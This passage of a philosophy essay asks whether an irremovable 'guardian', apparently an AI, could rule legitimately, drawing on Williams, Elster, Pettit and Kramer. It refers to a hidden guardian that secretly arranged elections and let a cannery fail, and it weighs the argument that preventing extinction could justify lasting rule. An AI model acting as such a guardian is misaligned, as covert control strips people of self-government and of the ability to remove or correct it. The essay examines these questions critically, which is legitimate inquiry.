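Weber adds that a ruler can sometimes do without his subjects' belief if they are helpless and his staff stand by him. A king whose soldiers stop believing in him is in danger even if the peasants are quiet. A guardian with its own machines would not need soldiers, so it could stay in power for centuries even if no one thought it had a right to rule, and its stability would not be evidence that people believed in it.

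### Acceptance that power produces

If most people sincerely believed the guardian had a right to rule, it would be legitimate in the descriptive sense. Whether their belief would also help make the guardian morally legitimate depends partly on how they came to hold it.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams proposed what he called the critical theory principle, which he discusses in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). It holds that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if that same power, by coercion, produced the acceptance. Applied to a guardian, the argument has five steps:

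1. A ruler that forces people to obey owes them a justification, because being able to force them does not give it the right to.
2. If people accept the justification, this normally counts in the ruler's favor.
3. It does not count if the ruler's coercive power produced their acceptance, since the ruler could then have obtained it even with a bad justification.
4. The guardian's coercive power produced people's acceptance of its rule.
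5. Therefore, their acceptance does not count in the guardian's favor.

The conclusion implies only that the guardian can't cite an opinion poll as proof of its right to rule. It might still have that right for some other reason, for example because humanity would die out without it.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. It is plainly true if the guardian shut down every newspaper that criticized it and filled the schools with praise of its rule. It is less clearly true if people accepted the guardian because it had prevented wars. The guardian used its power to prevent those wars, but people could be responding to the peace rather than to the power. The step is hardest to judge if the guardian never tried to persuade anybody, and people talked themselves into accepting it because they could not get rid of it.

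### Adaptive preferences

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined this last possibility in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when someone stops wanting something because she can't have it, through a process she neither chooses nor notices. The speed-limit and phone-ban experiments may have produced a mild version of this within a few minutes.

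Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with two similar changes in what a person wants. She may deliberately train herself to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists try to do. She may also learn from experience, for example by trying both city and country life and deciding she prefers the country. A preference learned this way should last when she can choose again, whereas a merely adaptive preference will tend to reverse once the lost option returns.

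This suggests a test for a woman who says she no longer cares about self-government. If the guardian offered to leave and she immediately wanted to vote on everything, her indifference was probably adaptive. An irremovable guardian might never offer this, but it could let one island govern itself for ten years. The test would be imperfect because the islanders might expect the guardian to rescue them if they governed badly. It would also matter whether they could refuse to take the guardian back.

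Elster also argues that oppressed people can invent a justification for their oppression on their own. If so, a guardian could honestly deny having manipulated anybody. Whether its coercive power "produced" the acceptance would then depend on how broadly we interpret "produced". I think Williams's principle should still apply when people accept the guardian only because they cannot remove it. They would have talked themselves into a much worse guardian for the same reason, so their acceptance is hardly evidence that this one is justified.

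### Why some adapted acceptance might still count

Adapting to something you can't change is often sensible. A man of fifty who stops wanting to be a professional dancer has not made a mistake, even if he never consciously decided to stop. The philosopher Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that such preferences can be worth pursuing if the person would endorse them on reflection. A woman who stops thinking about the guardian and enjoys her garden may be living as well as she can. But her good reasons for making peace with the guardian's rule don't show that the rule is justified, just as a prisoner can be wise to make the best of a long sentence even if he was wrongly convicted.

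People might also judge the guardian by its results. Someone who has compared thirty years of peace with the century before and concluded that the guardian governs well has evidence for her belief, and it seems wrong to dismiss it merely because she can't remove the guardian. But much of her evidence may come from the guardian's own records. And even if the results show that the guardian is competent, that may not be enough to give it the right to rule, just as a surgeon who cures a patient without his consent may still have had no right to operate.

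The broadest reply is that existing institutions shape everyone's political beliefs. Children in democracies learn in state schools that democracy is good, and most grow up believing it. If that influence disqualified their acceptance, no government could appeal to its people's support.

Williams saw this problem and did not want to reject every belief that people learn under a government. He suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. A Danish woman who learns that her teachers encouraged her to favor democracy can read its critics and look at countries without it, and she will probably still favor it. If a woman who accepted the guardian learned that it had chosen her teachers and kept its critics out of print, she might well change her mind. If she looked into this thoroughly and still accepted the guardian, Williams's principle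 would give no reason to ignore her opinion.

In practice, it would be hard to know when someone had understood enough. The guardian might know better than anyone how a person came to her beliefs, and she would have to decide whether to trust its explanation. The test would be easier to apply if the guardian's critics could publish freely and people read their work.

### Whether a kindly master still dominates

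Even if people's acceptance of the guardian proved genuine, an objection from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would still apply. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom requires more than being left alone. A kindly master may never give his slave an unwelcome order, but he could give one at any time, and she could not stop him. Pettit says the master dominates her because he has the power to interfere in her life at will.

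By this standard, an irremovable guardian would dominate everyone completely, however well it treated them. Pettit thinks a state can avoid dominating its citizens only if they share control over what it does, for example through elections and effective ways to challenge its decisions. The guardian could consult people about carbon emissions or fishing quotas, but they could not force it to keep doing so. It would still dominate them if they approved of it, just as a master still has power over someone who likes him very much.

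The philosopher Matthew Kramer answers that the likelihood of interference matters. He imagines a gentle giant, far stronger and cleverer than his neighbors, who could easily rule them but hates the idea and lives alone in the hills. If there is almost no chance of the giant ever interfering, Kramer sees little sense in calling the neighbors unfree. People might say the same of a guardian whose values had stayed stable for a thousand years.

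Pettit replies to arguments of this type that if a low chance of interference were enough for freedom, an enslaved woman could make herself freer by flattering her master until he left her alone. Most people would say she had only learned to live with him, and it would be hard to say otherwise of Henrik if only politeness protected his quota. Kramer could answer that her need to flatter is itself a restriction, because she can't both do as she likes and speak her mind.

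Kramer's giant also differs from the hidden guardian because he stays in the hills, while the guardian arranged elections and let a cannery fail. Even if the guardian is unlikely to harm anyone in the future, it has already interfered in people's most important common decisions without their knowledge. Kramer's answer works better for a guardian that only watches and would step in to stop an extinction.

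### Predicting acceptance and judging the rule

Someone who predicts that people would accept a guardian need not think it has a right to rule. A forecaster in 1600 could have correctly predicted that most Europeans would go on sincerely believing for another generation that God had chosen their kings, but that belief gave the kings no divine right. Hechter's theory that fair and effective foreign rule becomes legitimate is likewise about what people will believe. Conversely, if a guardian really were the only thing preventing extinction, it might have some right to stay even if nearly everyone hated it.

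Predicting whether the public will accept the guardian also requires different evidence from judging what that acceptance is worth morally. Knowing what tends to cause acceptance is enough for a prediction, but the moral judgment depends on whether people accepted the guardian for good reasons or because of a psychological bias. If permanence makes people approve of whatever they can't change, the public is more likely to stay calm, but its approval is weaker evidence that the guardian deserves it.
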